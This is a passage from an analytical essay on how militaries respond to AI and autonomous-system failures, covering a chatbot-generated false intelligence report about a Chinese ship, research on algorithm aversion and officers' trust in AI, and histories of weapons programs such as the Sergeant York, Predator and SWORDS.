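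The original mistake in Minab was human, but in a near miss a few weeks or months later, a chatbot made the mistake and a person eventually caught it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war, an intelligence report had circulated across the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

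Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives a fuller account of CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out.

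The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which was wrong about the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

That last judgment is one person's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship by force could have led to shooting, particularly during another war. But the bombing of the Chinese embassy in 1999 killed three people and did not lead to war, so a wrongful boarding would not necessarily have led to one either. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

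The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer on a screen looks like something to verify, but officers are used to trusting standard intelligence reports, partly because an analyst has normally examined the evidence. This report had the standard format without that analysis. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials treated it as regular intelligence.

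Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, told Keating (*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes this worse because people can more easily be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

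Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. This fits the analyst reasonably well, who apparently accepted a wrong answer from a machine, although TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has established whether the analyst knew about the error. It does not fit the officials who received the report, because they seem not to have known that AI was involved and so could not have trusted it too much. They trusted a colleague and a familiar format, much as the air warfare adviser on the *Vincennes* passed on a shipmate's altitude reports. Training those officials to be skeptical of AI could have helped only if the report had disclosed its use.

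A human check caught the false report on the Chinese ship, while the reviews before the Minab strike missed the wrong classification. One reason may be that the officials checking the ship report went back to the underlying intelligence, whereas the Minab reviewers kept relying on the classification itself. The ship operation also left more time, because a boarding party has to travel to the ship and a commander can call it back until it arrives. But nobody has reported what made the officials look again, so it could have been a routine step, a suspicious detail or luck.

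One success is also weak evidence of how often such checks work. A source told CNN that this was not the only time an AI tool had invented something in intelligence work. Some of those errors may have passed into decisions unnoticed, in which case they would not have become news stories. Officials also told CNN that different parts of the military use different tools under inconsistent rules, with no single standard for verifying AI output before commanders act on it.

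Full automation would have been worse here, because no one would have been there to stop the boarding if the report had triggered it directly. A slower process would probably have helped, since the officials found the mistake once they took the time to look. Checking the report before it circulated would have been better still, because they could have deleted a draft instead of recalling aircraft.

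The easiest safeguard would have been to check the chatbot's answer against the manifest. The report could have linked to the manifest and noted that AI had interpreted it, so that any recipient could make the same check. How well this would have worked depends on the cargo. Almost anyone could have spotted the mistake if the manifest listed machine parts for a textile factory. But if it listed an alloy or a pump with both civilian and nuclear uses, an officer reading it might have found the chatbot's answer plausible, and only a specialist could have corrected it.

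## How seeing errors changes soldiers' willingness to use a system

An officer who learns that a chatbot was wrong about a ship's cargo may hesitate to use one again. If enough officers react that way, a public failure could slow a whole force. Psychologists have studied this reaction mostly in civilians, and their best-known finding is more than ten years old.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, participants acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions beside the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and learned the results, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own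 predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. In other experiments, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, or chose between the model's predictions and another participant's.

The model was more accurate than people in every experiment, but participants who had seen its predictions were less likely to choose it. The table compares participants who saw both human predictions and the model's with those who never saw the model's. The last column is an estimate from the paper's statistical tests, assuming about half of the participants compared chose the model.

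| Experiment | Participants | Model's average error | People's average error | Fall in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 361 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | about 40 points |
| Airline passengers | 410 | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks | about 13 points |
| Airline passengers, repeated | 1,036 | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks | about 16 points |
| Students, model against another person | 354 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles | about 24 points |

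The remaining experiment, with 206 people, showed everyone both the model's and the human's predictions, so it had no comparison group. Across all five experiments, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

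People seem to lose more confidence in a machine than in themselves after seeing mistakes. In the first experiment, seeing the model's predictions lowered average confidence in it from about 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Participants who saw only their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's, rated their confidence in themselves at 2.5 instead of 2.7, a difference that was not statistically significant.

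The finding may not carry over to soldiers, because the model in the study really was better than people. In the Pentagon's 2024 data, Maven identified objects less accurately than human analysts, so an analyst who stopped relying on it for that task after an error might simply have learned that it was unreliable.

### Early errors, late errors and regaining trust

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) concluded that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. The apparent conflict with the 2015 experiments disappears if people start out with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes. Participants in the 2015 experiments who had not yet seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in the human. Logg and colleagues cite research, including a 2002 paper by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people relied more on human judgment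 after seeing an algorithm err.

An early error probably does more damage than a late one, although the 2015 experiments cannot show this because participants saw the whole series of predictions before they chose. If a system is right 38 times out of 40 and both errors come in the first two uses, a soldier may stop using it and never see the 38 correct answers. Had the same errors come last, the soldier would already have had a long record to weigh them against. But by then the soldier may have stopped checking the system and may not notice the errors.

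A force could avoid the first problem by running the system in the background for a while as analysts work without it, then showing them its full record. This would restore their trust only if the system had performed well.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reported three experiments in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This may be part of the appeal of keeping a human in the loop. An officer who can adjust a proposed strike may be more willing to use the software, whether or not the adjustments make the strike more accurate. Allowing adjustments could therefore bring officers back to a system they were right to stop using.

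### The controllers who wanted a pilot overhead

The best-known military survey on trusting machines concerned remotely piloted drones, not AI. Between 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked about 450 US troops who direct air strikes from the ground, or help to do so, whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone in various combat scenarios. When both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk, 63 percent preferred a crewed aircraft, according to the original article as quoted in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018). In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one A-10 attack jet with a pilot in it than ten remotely piloted ones.

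Both options in the interview question were A-10s, so affection for the aircraft cannot fully explain why controllers wanted the one with a pilot on board. Askonas, a political scientist, and Howard, who had directed air strikes in Iraq, thought the question measured that affection. Controllers did like the A-10. Macdonald and Schneider's surveys drew more than 100 unprompted comments naming a preferred aircraft, and War on the Rocks reports that 48 percent of them named the A-10, compared with 13 percent for the runner-up. A better objection is that nobody had worked with a remotely piloted A-10, so controllers had to imagine how well it would perform.

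Controllers' preference for crewed aircraft does not seem to stem from drones having a worse safety record. Askonas and Howard found only one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan of a drone killing or injuring US troops by mistake, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft. They acknowledge that there were more crewed aircraft, so the counts do not show which was safer per strike. But few controllers can have turned against drones because they saw one hit American troops.

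Askonas and Howard blamed unfamiliarity instead, and expected trust to grow as more troops worked with drones. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) tested this with survey data. Service in Iraq or Afghanistan made no significant difference, and neither did having directed an armed drone in combat. On average, drones accounted for 20 percent of the strikes and other missions respondents had directed. Respondents above that average liked drones slightly more, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 31 percent of the time.

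Personal contact with drone crews looked more promising. Controllers had met the crew beforehand 12 percent of the time for crewed aircraft and 6 percent of the time for drones. Those with more contact than average were twice as likely to prefer drones, though this too could have been chance (p = 0.11). The data therefore neither confirm nor rule out the idea that familiarity builds trust. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, people with a little experience of AI relied on it too much, which is another reason for caution.

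Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one. By that definition, later events suggested more trust in drones than their survey did. A reply in War on the Rocks quotes a unit commander on the "endless demand" for armed drones during the battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa, when other aircraft were also available. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) likewise argued that troops would learn to trust drones. But a commander can ask for drones because they stay overhead for hours, even if the controllers on the ground would still prefer crewed aircraft.

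### What officers and cadets say about AI

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, asked more directly about AI in an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw many of their future generals and admirals. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* reports nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system in a large war and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, such as the system's precision, how much a person controlled it and how many civilians died.

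In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) converts the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives some of the results.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.4 |
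| Most civilian deaths instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |

Civilian deaths mattered about three times as much to the officers as precision or autonomy. These deaths are the closest thing in the survey to a failure, but the officers read about them as one feature among nine and did not see a system they had been using make a mistake. The descriptions also left unclear whether the deaths resulted from errors or from strikes on the intended targets.

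Officers' average trust in AI was higher than Lushenko's conclusion that they remain skeptical suggests. Trust in fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, slightly above the midpoint, and trust in the most precise systems averaged 0.70. Only trust in the systems that killed the most civilians was clearly below the midpoint, at 0.47.

A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed a lot to the mission. In the West Point experiment, by contrast, cadets usually rejected wrong advice. The results may differ partly because accepting some errors in a hypothetical war is easier than ignoring an error on the screen.

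Another experiment at the two war colleges that October measured officers' trust in AI separately from their support for it. Officers read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, while a comparison group read a description without these details. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports that when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, trust was 18.8 percent lower than in the comparison group and support was 18.3 percent lower. When AI made battlefield decisions under machine oversight, support differed from the comparison group by only about 6.5 percent, and officers supported the technology significantly more than they trusted it.

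Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they dislike. Officers may also reasonably want a system they doubt will work perfectly, because a rival's forces would otherwise act faster.

Lushenko cites research by Glikson and Woolley showing that high initial trust in AI declines as users encounter errors and poor performance. Neither Lushenko's surveys nor Macdonald and Schneider's measured trust before and after a failure. Researchers could test how far this decline in trust applies to soldiers by giving several groups the same targeting aid with the same number of errors, early for some groups and late for others, and then letting everyone choose whether to keep using it.

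### What people in the military blame for slow adoption

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, draws on interviews about autonomous drones with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defense industry and universities. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

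Distrust after a failure is not one of the eight obstacles Steckler lists, though trust comes up under several of them. He does not count how many interviewees blamed each obstacle, so readers cannot tell from the study how much of the delay is due to distrust. In his examples, he devotes much more space to money, purchasing rules, factories and training than to distrust.

In 2023, the Pentagon's Replicator program promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by August 2025. Two officials who worked on the program told Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles were a key reason. Replicator lacked its own budget line and depended on money from the military services, so the services could insist on using their existing contracts. A committee of officers, some of whom may have lacked technical expertise, chose the drones. Units then received the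 drones without guidance on how to use them.

Certification takes time too. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing and evaluation account for 21 percent of the development costs of fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. Ukraine has cut approval of new uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Faster testing does not always increase adoption, because soldiers then discover more of the faults themselves. In May 2025, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to its testing office's staff and 80 percent to the office's budget. If Dietvorst and colleagues' findings apply to soldiers, those cuts could speed up deliveries but make soldiers less willing to use the systems they receive.

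Steckler's clearest case of distrust arose without a prior failure. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler, who heard about the episode from a defense official, attributes it to a lack of doctrine and training. The delay may also have been sensible, since it is risky to learn how new software behaves while a ship is under missile attack.

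The Army's RQ-7 Shadow drone is a closer example of distrust based on experience. From 2014, the Army paired the Shadow with Apache attack helicopters, but the drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. One company commander told Steckler that they had "more reliable and lethal" ways to watch the enemy. The Shadow was an aging, remotely controlled aircraft, so this case shows how soldiers treat equipment that disappoints them, not how they react to AI errors.

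### Why an institution can adopt what its soldiers distrust

Soldiers who distrusted the Shadow drones left them at home when they went to war, but this did little to change what the Army funded, and it kept pairing Shadows with Apaches until 2025. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army named its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the program. He blames a culture that rewards persistence and reports of success, and a lack of ways for junior leaders to pass on their doubts.

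One reason is that different people buy a system, order its use and operate it, so the buyers may never see it fail. Most of the drones that Replicator delivered were Switchblades, which had struggled against jamming in Ukraine. Elected officials can also keep a system in use when a service no longer wants it. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone and spend the money on one better suited to electronic warfare, but congressional committees have repeatedly blocked it.

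The people who order a system's use may also judge its mistakes differently from the people who operate it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more likely to bet on a model against another person than against themselves, though the evidence is only suggestive because it compares separate experiments. A commander choosing between software and an analyst is comparing the software with another person, while the analyst is comparing it with themselves and may fear being replaced. If both see the same error, the analyst may lose faith in the software while the commander still prefers it to the analyst.

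The effect of an operator's distrust also depends on the kind of system. A unit can leave a drone in its box, but a junior analyst cannot easily opt out of a platform that the whole headquarters uses to prepare targets. An intelligence official credits image recognition with raising the number of targets US forces could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and the addition of Claude with raising it to 5,000. At that scale, an analyst who distrusts the software may have to use it anyway to keep up with everyone else.

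In Ukraine, wide use of AI coexists with distrust of it. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that no branch of the military they had spoken to trusted the technology yet. Steckler quotes Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as saying in August 2025 that AI was used "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes. Necessity explains much of this. AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to a CSIS report that Steckler cites. A soldier who distrusts such a drone could still choose it over one that usually fails to reach its target.

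Ukrainian units can also act on their doubts quickly. Asked about new technology that fails at the front, one soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." They can do this because many of the drones are cheap and the unit has others. The captain who delayed the software update had similar freedom. Operators who distrust a system but have neither an alternative nor the authority to refuse it may only complain or find workarounds, like the sailors on the *McCain* who turned off their touchscreen.

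Counting installations would miss much of this. Usage logs would show whether a headquarters had stopped opening a system after a bad error, but they could also mislead, because an officer under orders might open the system every day and ignore its advice, or approve its proposals without believing in them.

Surveys have the opposite weakness, since an officer can express distrust on a questionnaire without giving anything up. One of Lushenko's respondents wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but then accepted that AI would be a big part of the future.

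## What became of military autonomy programs that failed early

Program histories are stronger evidence of how armed forces respond to failure than surveys are, because a service that cancels a program gives up money and a weapon it had said it needed. But most of the machines in these histories were remotely controlled and had only some automatic functions, and none was a decision aid that proposed targets to a headquarters.

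### Four predictions

A failure may discredit a technology for years. Kevin Fahey, the US Army official responsible for ground robots, feared this in 2008 after the gun on an armed robot moved without a command. In Gizmodo's *Combat robot attempts rebellion against human masters*, he suggests that the incident may have set the program back 10 to 20 years. If armed forces generally react this way, we would expect them to cut funding after a failure and wait a long time before trying again, even if they still need the machine.

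Armed forces could also learn from a failure. The program or its successor would then return with the fault corrected, and later programs would avoid the same mistake and reach soldiers sooner. Or war and rivalry could make failure matter so little that purchases would continue or even rise after bad results. Finally, a force might keep buying a system but give it fewer tasks or more supervision, much as the US military restricted Patriot after 2003 but kept it.

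Some of these can happen together, since a force can both correct a fault and restrict the machine. But if a service buys more of a machine right after it fails, the failure has not discredited it.

### Two cancellations in the 1980s

The Army wanted the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft vehicle with a crew of three, to protect its forward troops from Soviet helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. A radar and a computer directed its twin 40 mm guns. The Army planned to buy 614 vehicles for $4.04 billion and to have the first ones ready in six and a half years, about half the time its other major weapons took.

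To save time, the Army did less testing than usual before production. *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, describes how the contract added to the pressure. The Army could order more vehicles each year at a fixed price, but the deadlines were calendar dates that didn't depend on test results, so managers who waited for better evidence could lose a good price.

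In tests that ended in May 1985, the Sergeant York met 141 of 163 contract specifications. Some of its failures were in detecting targets and surviving countermeasures. The Army then tested the vehicle under realistic battlefield conditions for the first time, when production was already in its fourth year. The Army judged it significantly better than the weapon it would replace, but the Pentagon's independent testing office, which Congress had created in 1983, found it only marginally better than other available weapons and considered it unsuitable for combat.

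Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted the testing office's view and canceled the program on August 27, 1985, after the Army had received 64 vehicles. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Shooting Down a Loser* (1985) called it "extremely rare" to cancel a weapon, especially once production had begun. It reported that the government had already spent $1.8 billion and would avoid spending another $3 billion.

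The decision was easier because the Army had other air defense weapons that were nearly as good. Weinberger also had an assessment from outside the Army, and Time reports that Congress would release more money only if he certified that the gun met its specifications. Without that outside pressure, the Army's favorable verdict might have kept the program going.

The Army continued to pursue automated air defense after the failure. It planned a replacement, the Forward Area Air Defense System, and kept Patriot. Some of the lessons were already known. The Defense Department told GAO that its existing guidance already covered such risks and that it had knowingly accepted them.

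The Army's Aquila was a small remotely piloted aircraft for finding targets beyond soldiers' sight and directing artillery at them. Its estimated cost had grown by $1.9 billion since 1978, to $2.44 billion, according to GAO's *Results of Forthcoming Critical Tests Are Needed* (1984). In tests at Fort Hood, Texas, from November 1986 to March 1987, crews had to launch the aircraft on time, fly it, find a target, direct artillery at the target and recover the aircraft. They completed all five steps in 7 of 105 flights, according to GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987).

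That result was poor even by the Army's low standard. The Army had set a separate criterion for each step, and together these required success in at most 24 percent of missions, or about 25 of the 105 flights. Such a low requirement can be easy to miss, because a 75 percent success rate for each step sounds acceptable, but a mission with five such steps succeeds only about 24 percent of the time.

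The Defense Department argued that the problems came largely from soldiers not knowing how to use Aquila. The Army's tests partly supported this. Testers estimated a 69 percent chance of a mission without a serious failure when they counted only equipment faults, and 49 percent when they also counted operators' mistakes. GAO still thought the worst problems, such as those with launching the aircraft and detecting targets, were mainly technical. Aquila may also have performed worse than the test results showed. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Lockheed, the manufacturer, had repeatedly inflated test scores, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed Accused of Cheating on Army Aircraft’s Flight Tests*.

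Congress removed Aquila's funding in 1988 and directed the Pentagon to combine it with other remotely piloted vehicles, but did not tell the services to stop developing drones. The Pentagon set up a joint office, and the services wrote a common plan for families of drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### How much later programs learned

GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1997) concluded that the Pentagon was repeating earlier mistakes with a new drone, the Outrider. The Pentagon planned to award production contracts before adequate testing, and it had underestimated the work of fitting the parts together, as it had with two previous drones, Hunter and Pioneer.

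Two years later, GAO was more positive. LegiStorm's *Aquila Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, a list of GAO reports on Aquila, includes an August 1999 report titled "DOD's Demonstration Approach Has Improved Project Outcomes". In a demonstration, a force tries out a few aircraft before committing to a large purchase. The Predator began this way. The Pentagon therefore seems to have learned something from its early drones, but only after repeating some of the same mistakes for about a decade.

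A clearer example is the Army's THAAD missile defense system, which destroys ballistic missiles by hitting them at high altitude. In flight tests from 1995 to 1999, it missed in its first six attempts. The *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that had opposed the Sergeant York, attributes the misses to an overly optimistic schedule, inadequate ground testing and poor quality control. In 1998, an expert panel concluded that the program had "rushed to failure".

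After its early failures, THAAD hit its target twice, and the Pentagon let development continue with a redesigned missile. The new plan required five successful intercepts before the second limited purchase. The Army had learned from the failures, which is evidence that failure can improve a weapon. But the failures also delayed the program by several years, so the case is not evidence that failure speeds adoption.

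Corrections can also be incomplete. In a Patriot test in the spring of 2000, the newest version misidentified objects and fired at debris. Developers released new software that September, but in 2003 a Patriot system still classified a British jet as a missile.

### The Predator

The US military used the remotely piloted Predator for surveillance over the Balkans in the 1990s. In 1998, the Air Force planned to have 12 systems, each with several aircraft, for about $605 million, according to DOT&E's *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*. The aircraft did badly in realistic tests in October 2000. Its infrared camera, for example, gave operators a 5 percent chance of recognizing a tank, compared with a goal of 90 percent.

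Thomas Christie, the Pentagon's chief tester, presented these results in a report dated September 2001. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* quotes the verdict that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable".

The Southeast Missourian's *Problems plague spy plane despite Afghan successes* reports that one in eight of the Air Force's Predators crashed within six months of the start of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. President Bush's budget for 2003 nevertheless included $158 million to buy 22 more and upgrade the existing ones.

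A Predator could watch a compound for hours without risking a pilot, and once armed it could attack what it found. Crashes were also relatively affordable, because each aircraft cost less than $3.5 million. An Air Force official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that most of the roughly 20 Predators lost since the program began had gone down over enemy territory. Some losses may therefore have been due more to dangerous missions than to poor reliability.

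The purchases were also consistent with accepting the test results. Christie recognized the Predator's military value but pointed out that it did not meet the military's own requirements. In early 2002, he wrote that his office was looking for other programs in which an imperfect system would already be useful to troops, so that it could speed up their testing.

Work on arming the Predator began in the spring of 1999, according to a history by the journalist Richard Whittle. The war that followed September 11 sped up this work, and the Hoover Institution credits Air Force Secretary James Roche with cutting the remaining red tape after the attacks and arming the aircraft.

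The Predator's role expanded after the failure, from finding targets to attacking them as well. But people still flew the aircraft and decided when to fire. Its success in war therefore shows that a force may give an unreliable machine more tasks, but it is not evidence that the force will give the machine more authority.

### SWORDS in Iraq

The SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun, failed as a program even though the Army sent three of them to Iraq in 2007. US forces already had more than 5,000 ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, nearly all of them unarmed, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007). A human was in the loop for every shot, because a SWORDS could fire only when its operator had identified a target on video and pressed a button, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army’s Latest Recruits for Iraq*.

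SWORDS robots had moved three times without a command. In Gizmodo's *Combat robots not being withdrawn from Iraq*, manufacturer Foster-Miller attributes one movement to a loose wire, one to a broken solder joint and one to a burnt-out motor that let a robot slide down a hill. Engadget reports that all three happened before the Army certified the robot as safe in 2006, and that each led to further safeguards. Fahey confirmed that no robot had fired when it shouldn't have and that nobody was hurt.

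Senior Army leaders were still uneasy. National Defense's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reports that units kept the robots in fixed positions. Robert Quinn, a vice president at Foster-Miller, asked why anyone would keep a mobile weapon in place instead of putting a gun on a tripod. Quinn wanted the Army to let the robots move, but his question also suggests why the Army could manage without robots that stayed in place.

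He also said the Army had not worked out tactics for armed ground robots and couldn't until it had enough of them to train with. Restricting the three robots it had also made it harder for the Army to learn whether the restriction was necessary.

The Register (2008) compares SWORDS with the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft that was in active service even though its test flights had killed 30 people. Foster-Miller developed a successor to SWORDS, MAARS, with improved safety features, but in the following years armed ground robots appeared mainly in demonstrations. This record is the best support for Fahey's prediction, but only for armed robots, since unarmed ones remained in wide use. The Army also had only three SWORDS in Iraq, so it gave up much less than it did with the Sergeant York.

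### Israel's barrier around Gaza

Israel's $1.1 billion barrier along the Gaza border had radar, cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* describes how, on October 7, 2023, Hamas used drones it could easily have bought online to disable the cameras and guns. Three observation balloons, meant as a second line of defense, had already stopped working.

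The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* also mentions snipers, and a source told Israel Hayom that Hamas's suicide drones did little damage. So it is unclear how much of the breakdown any one weapon caused.

The guns failed because soldiers operated them remotely and could no longer do so once Hamas had knocked out the equipment, not because software chose a wrong target. Keeping a person in the loop is of little use if an enemy can easily disconnect that person.

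According to Ynet, a military inquiry found that confidence in the barrier had also led the army to keep fewer troops at the border. This resembles automation bias across a whole organization, but money mattered too. The Jerusalem Post reports that officials had rejected upgrades to the weapons because of the cost, and that only 14 tanks had crews that morning.

The Israeli military concluded that it should rely less on remote technology at the border. After studying the fall of one outpost, it recommended mandatory standards for outposts, with more armored buildings and combat trenches, according to Israel National News. Yet Israeli officers reportedly used Lavender's lists of suspected militants within weeks of the start of the war that followed. The military relied heavily on this automated system despite the failure of the earlier one because it wanted far more targets than its analysts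 could find by hand.

### DASH, Uran-9 and the Navy's drone boats

In the 1960s, the US Navy put a remotely controlled helicopter called DASH on its destroyers to attack submarines. The Navy lost more than half of its 746 DASHs at sea. Failures in electronics that had no backup caused over 80 percent of the operational losses, according to the NHA Historical Society. Haste was part of the problem, as it was in later programs. GAO's *Adverse Effects Of Producing Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopters Before Completion Of Development* (1970) examined the Navy's decision to start production before it had finished testing.

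The Navy ended production of the QH-50 DASH, an anti-submarine drone helicopter, in 1969 and officially blamed low reliability. The manufacturer pointed to the cost of the Vietnam War, in which the Navy had little need to hunt submarines. *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH* adds that crews had too little training and that many destroyers never received the new sonar planned for them. Some of the helicopters kept flying off Vietnam, using television cameras to look for targets. Others later helped the Army test the Sergeant York, according to *The incredible story of the QH-50 DASH* (2011).

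The Navy deployed its next unmanned helicopter, the Fire Scout, about 40 years after it stopped buying DASH. By then, people had largely forgotten DASH. Smithsonian Magazine's *D.A.S.H. Goes to War* corrects the magazine's earlier statement that Fire Scout was the Navy's first unmanned helicopter.

Russia tested the Uran-9, a remotely controlled miniature tank, in Syria. In April 2018, a researcher from the Russian Defense Ministry reported that operators could control it from only 300 to 500 meters away among low buildings, rather than from several kilometers. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, according to the American Foreign Policy Council.

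In January 2019, the head of the company that made the Uran-9 announced that it had entered service (Military Periscope, 2019). But in October 2021, General Oleg Salyukov said that Russia's ground forces would accept it during 2022 and hold trials to decide how many they needed (Janes, 2021). The 2019 announcement is therefore weak evidence of adoption, because a government can declare a weapon ready without giving many to soldiers.

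The US Navy's drone boats are the most recent case. During a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled, and another hit it and flew over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software fault. Weeks earlier, an accident with another autonomous boat had thrown the captain of a support boat into the water. David Jeans revealed the collision for Reuters that August. DroneXL's *US Navy drone boat program faces crashes* (2025) adds that program leaders had been dismissed and that the Pentagon had scrutinized the program.

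A law backed by President Trump provided nearly $5 billion for autonomous naval systems, according to The Independent's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology*. Trump signed the law on July 4, before the collision became public, so the funding doesn't show that rivalry with China outweighed the failure.

The accidents also do not seem to have sped up reform. In March 2025, Congress's auditors had recommended that the Navy reorganize how it develops such systems. More than a year later, the Navy had not fully done so, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Navy Improve Drone Development Via Reorganization, Iterative Approach*.

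### Which prediction fits best

| Program | What failed | People harmed | Need | Alternative | Effect on pace | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH, 1960s | Electronics | None reported | Low in Vietnam | Crewed aircraft | Production ended | From attack to spotting |
| Sergeant York, 1985 | Detection, reliability | None reported | High, but peacetime | Other air defenses | Canceled | None, program ended |
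| Aquila, 1987 | Launch, detection | None reported | Moderate | Crewed aircraft, other drones | Canceled | None, program ended |
| THAAD, 1995–1999 | Interceptor missile | None reported | High, but peacetime | Only partial | Delayed by years | Little change |
| Predator, 2000–2002 | Sensors, crashes | None reported | Very high | None as good | More purchases | Added attack |
| SWORDS, before 2006 | Wiring, motor | None | High | Gun on a tripod | Stalled | Fixed positions |
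| Uran-9, 2018 | Control link | None reported | Unclear | Crewed vehicles | Slow | Unclear |
| Gaza barrier, 2023 | Cameras, remote guns | About 1,200 killed in the attack | Very high | More troops | Other systems spread | More physical defenses planned |
| Navy drone boats, 2025 | Software | One person thrown overboard | High, rivalry with China | Crewed ships | No clear slowdown | Unknown |

The amount of harm a program caused explains little about whether it survived. SWORDS hurt nobody and stalled, while the V-22 entered service after crashes that killed 30 people. The number of faults does not explain survival well either, since the Sergeant York was cancelled despite meeting most of its specifications, and the Predator was kept while it was failing basic tasks.

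The prediction that fits best is that a program survives early failure when the need is urgent and nothing else can do the job nearly as well. Predators had no good substitute in Afghanistan, and THAAD could intercept missiles higher than Patriot could. The Army had alternatives to the Sergeant York and Aquila. SWORDS shows why the second condition matters, because American troops in Iraq urgently needed protection but did not need a robot to hold a machine gun in one place.

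Failure does not always discredit a military technology. The Army canceled the Sergeant York but still wanted automated air defense, and the services planned more drones after Aquila. DASH and SWORDS are stronger evidence that failure can discredit a technology, because long gaps followed both, but the Navy had other reasons for ending DASH.

Program managers sometimes learned from failure, especially in the THAAD program, but often they had already heard the lesson that realistic testing should come before large orders. It is therefore hard to believe that failures generally speed up later adoption.

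Armed forces narrowed Patriot's scope without slowing its spread, but that pattern is harder to find among programs that failed early. The restriction on SWORDS helped to stall the program. The difference may depend on how much of its original job a system can still do, since a Patriot battery is still valuable under tighter control, while a robot that cannot move has lost most of its purpose.

### Why these histories are weak evidence

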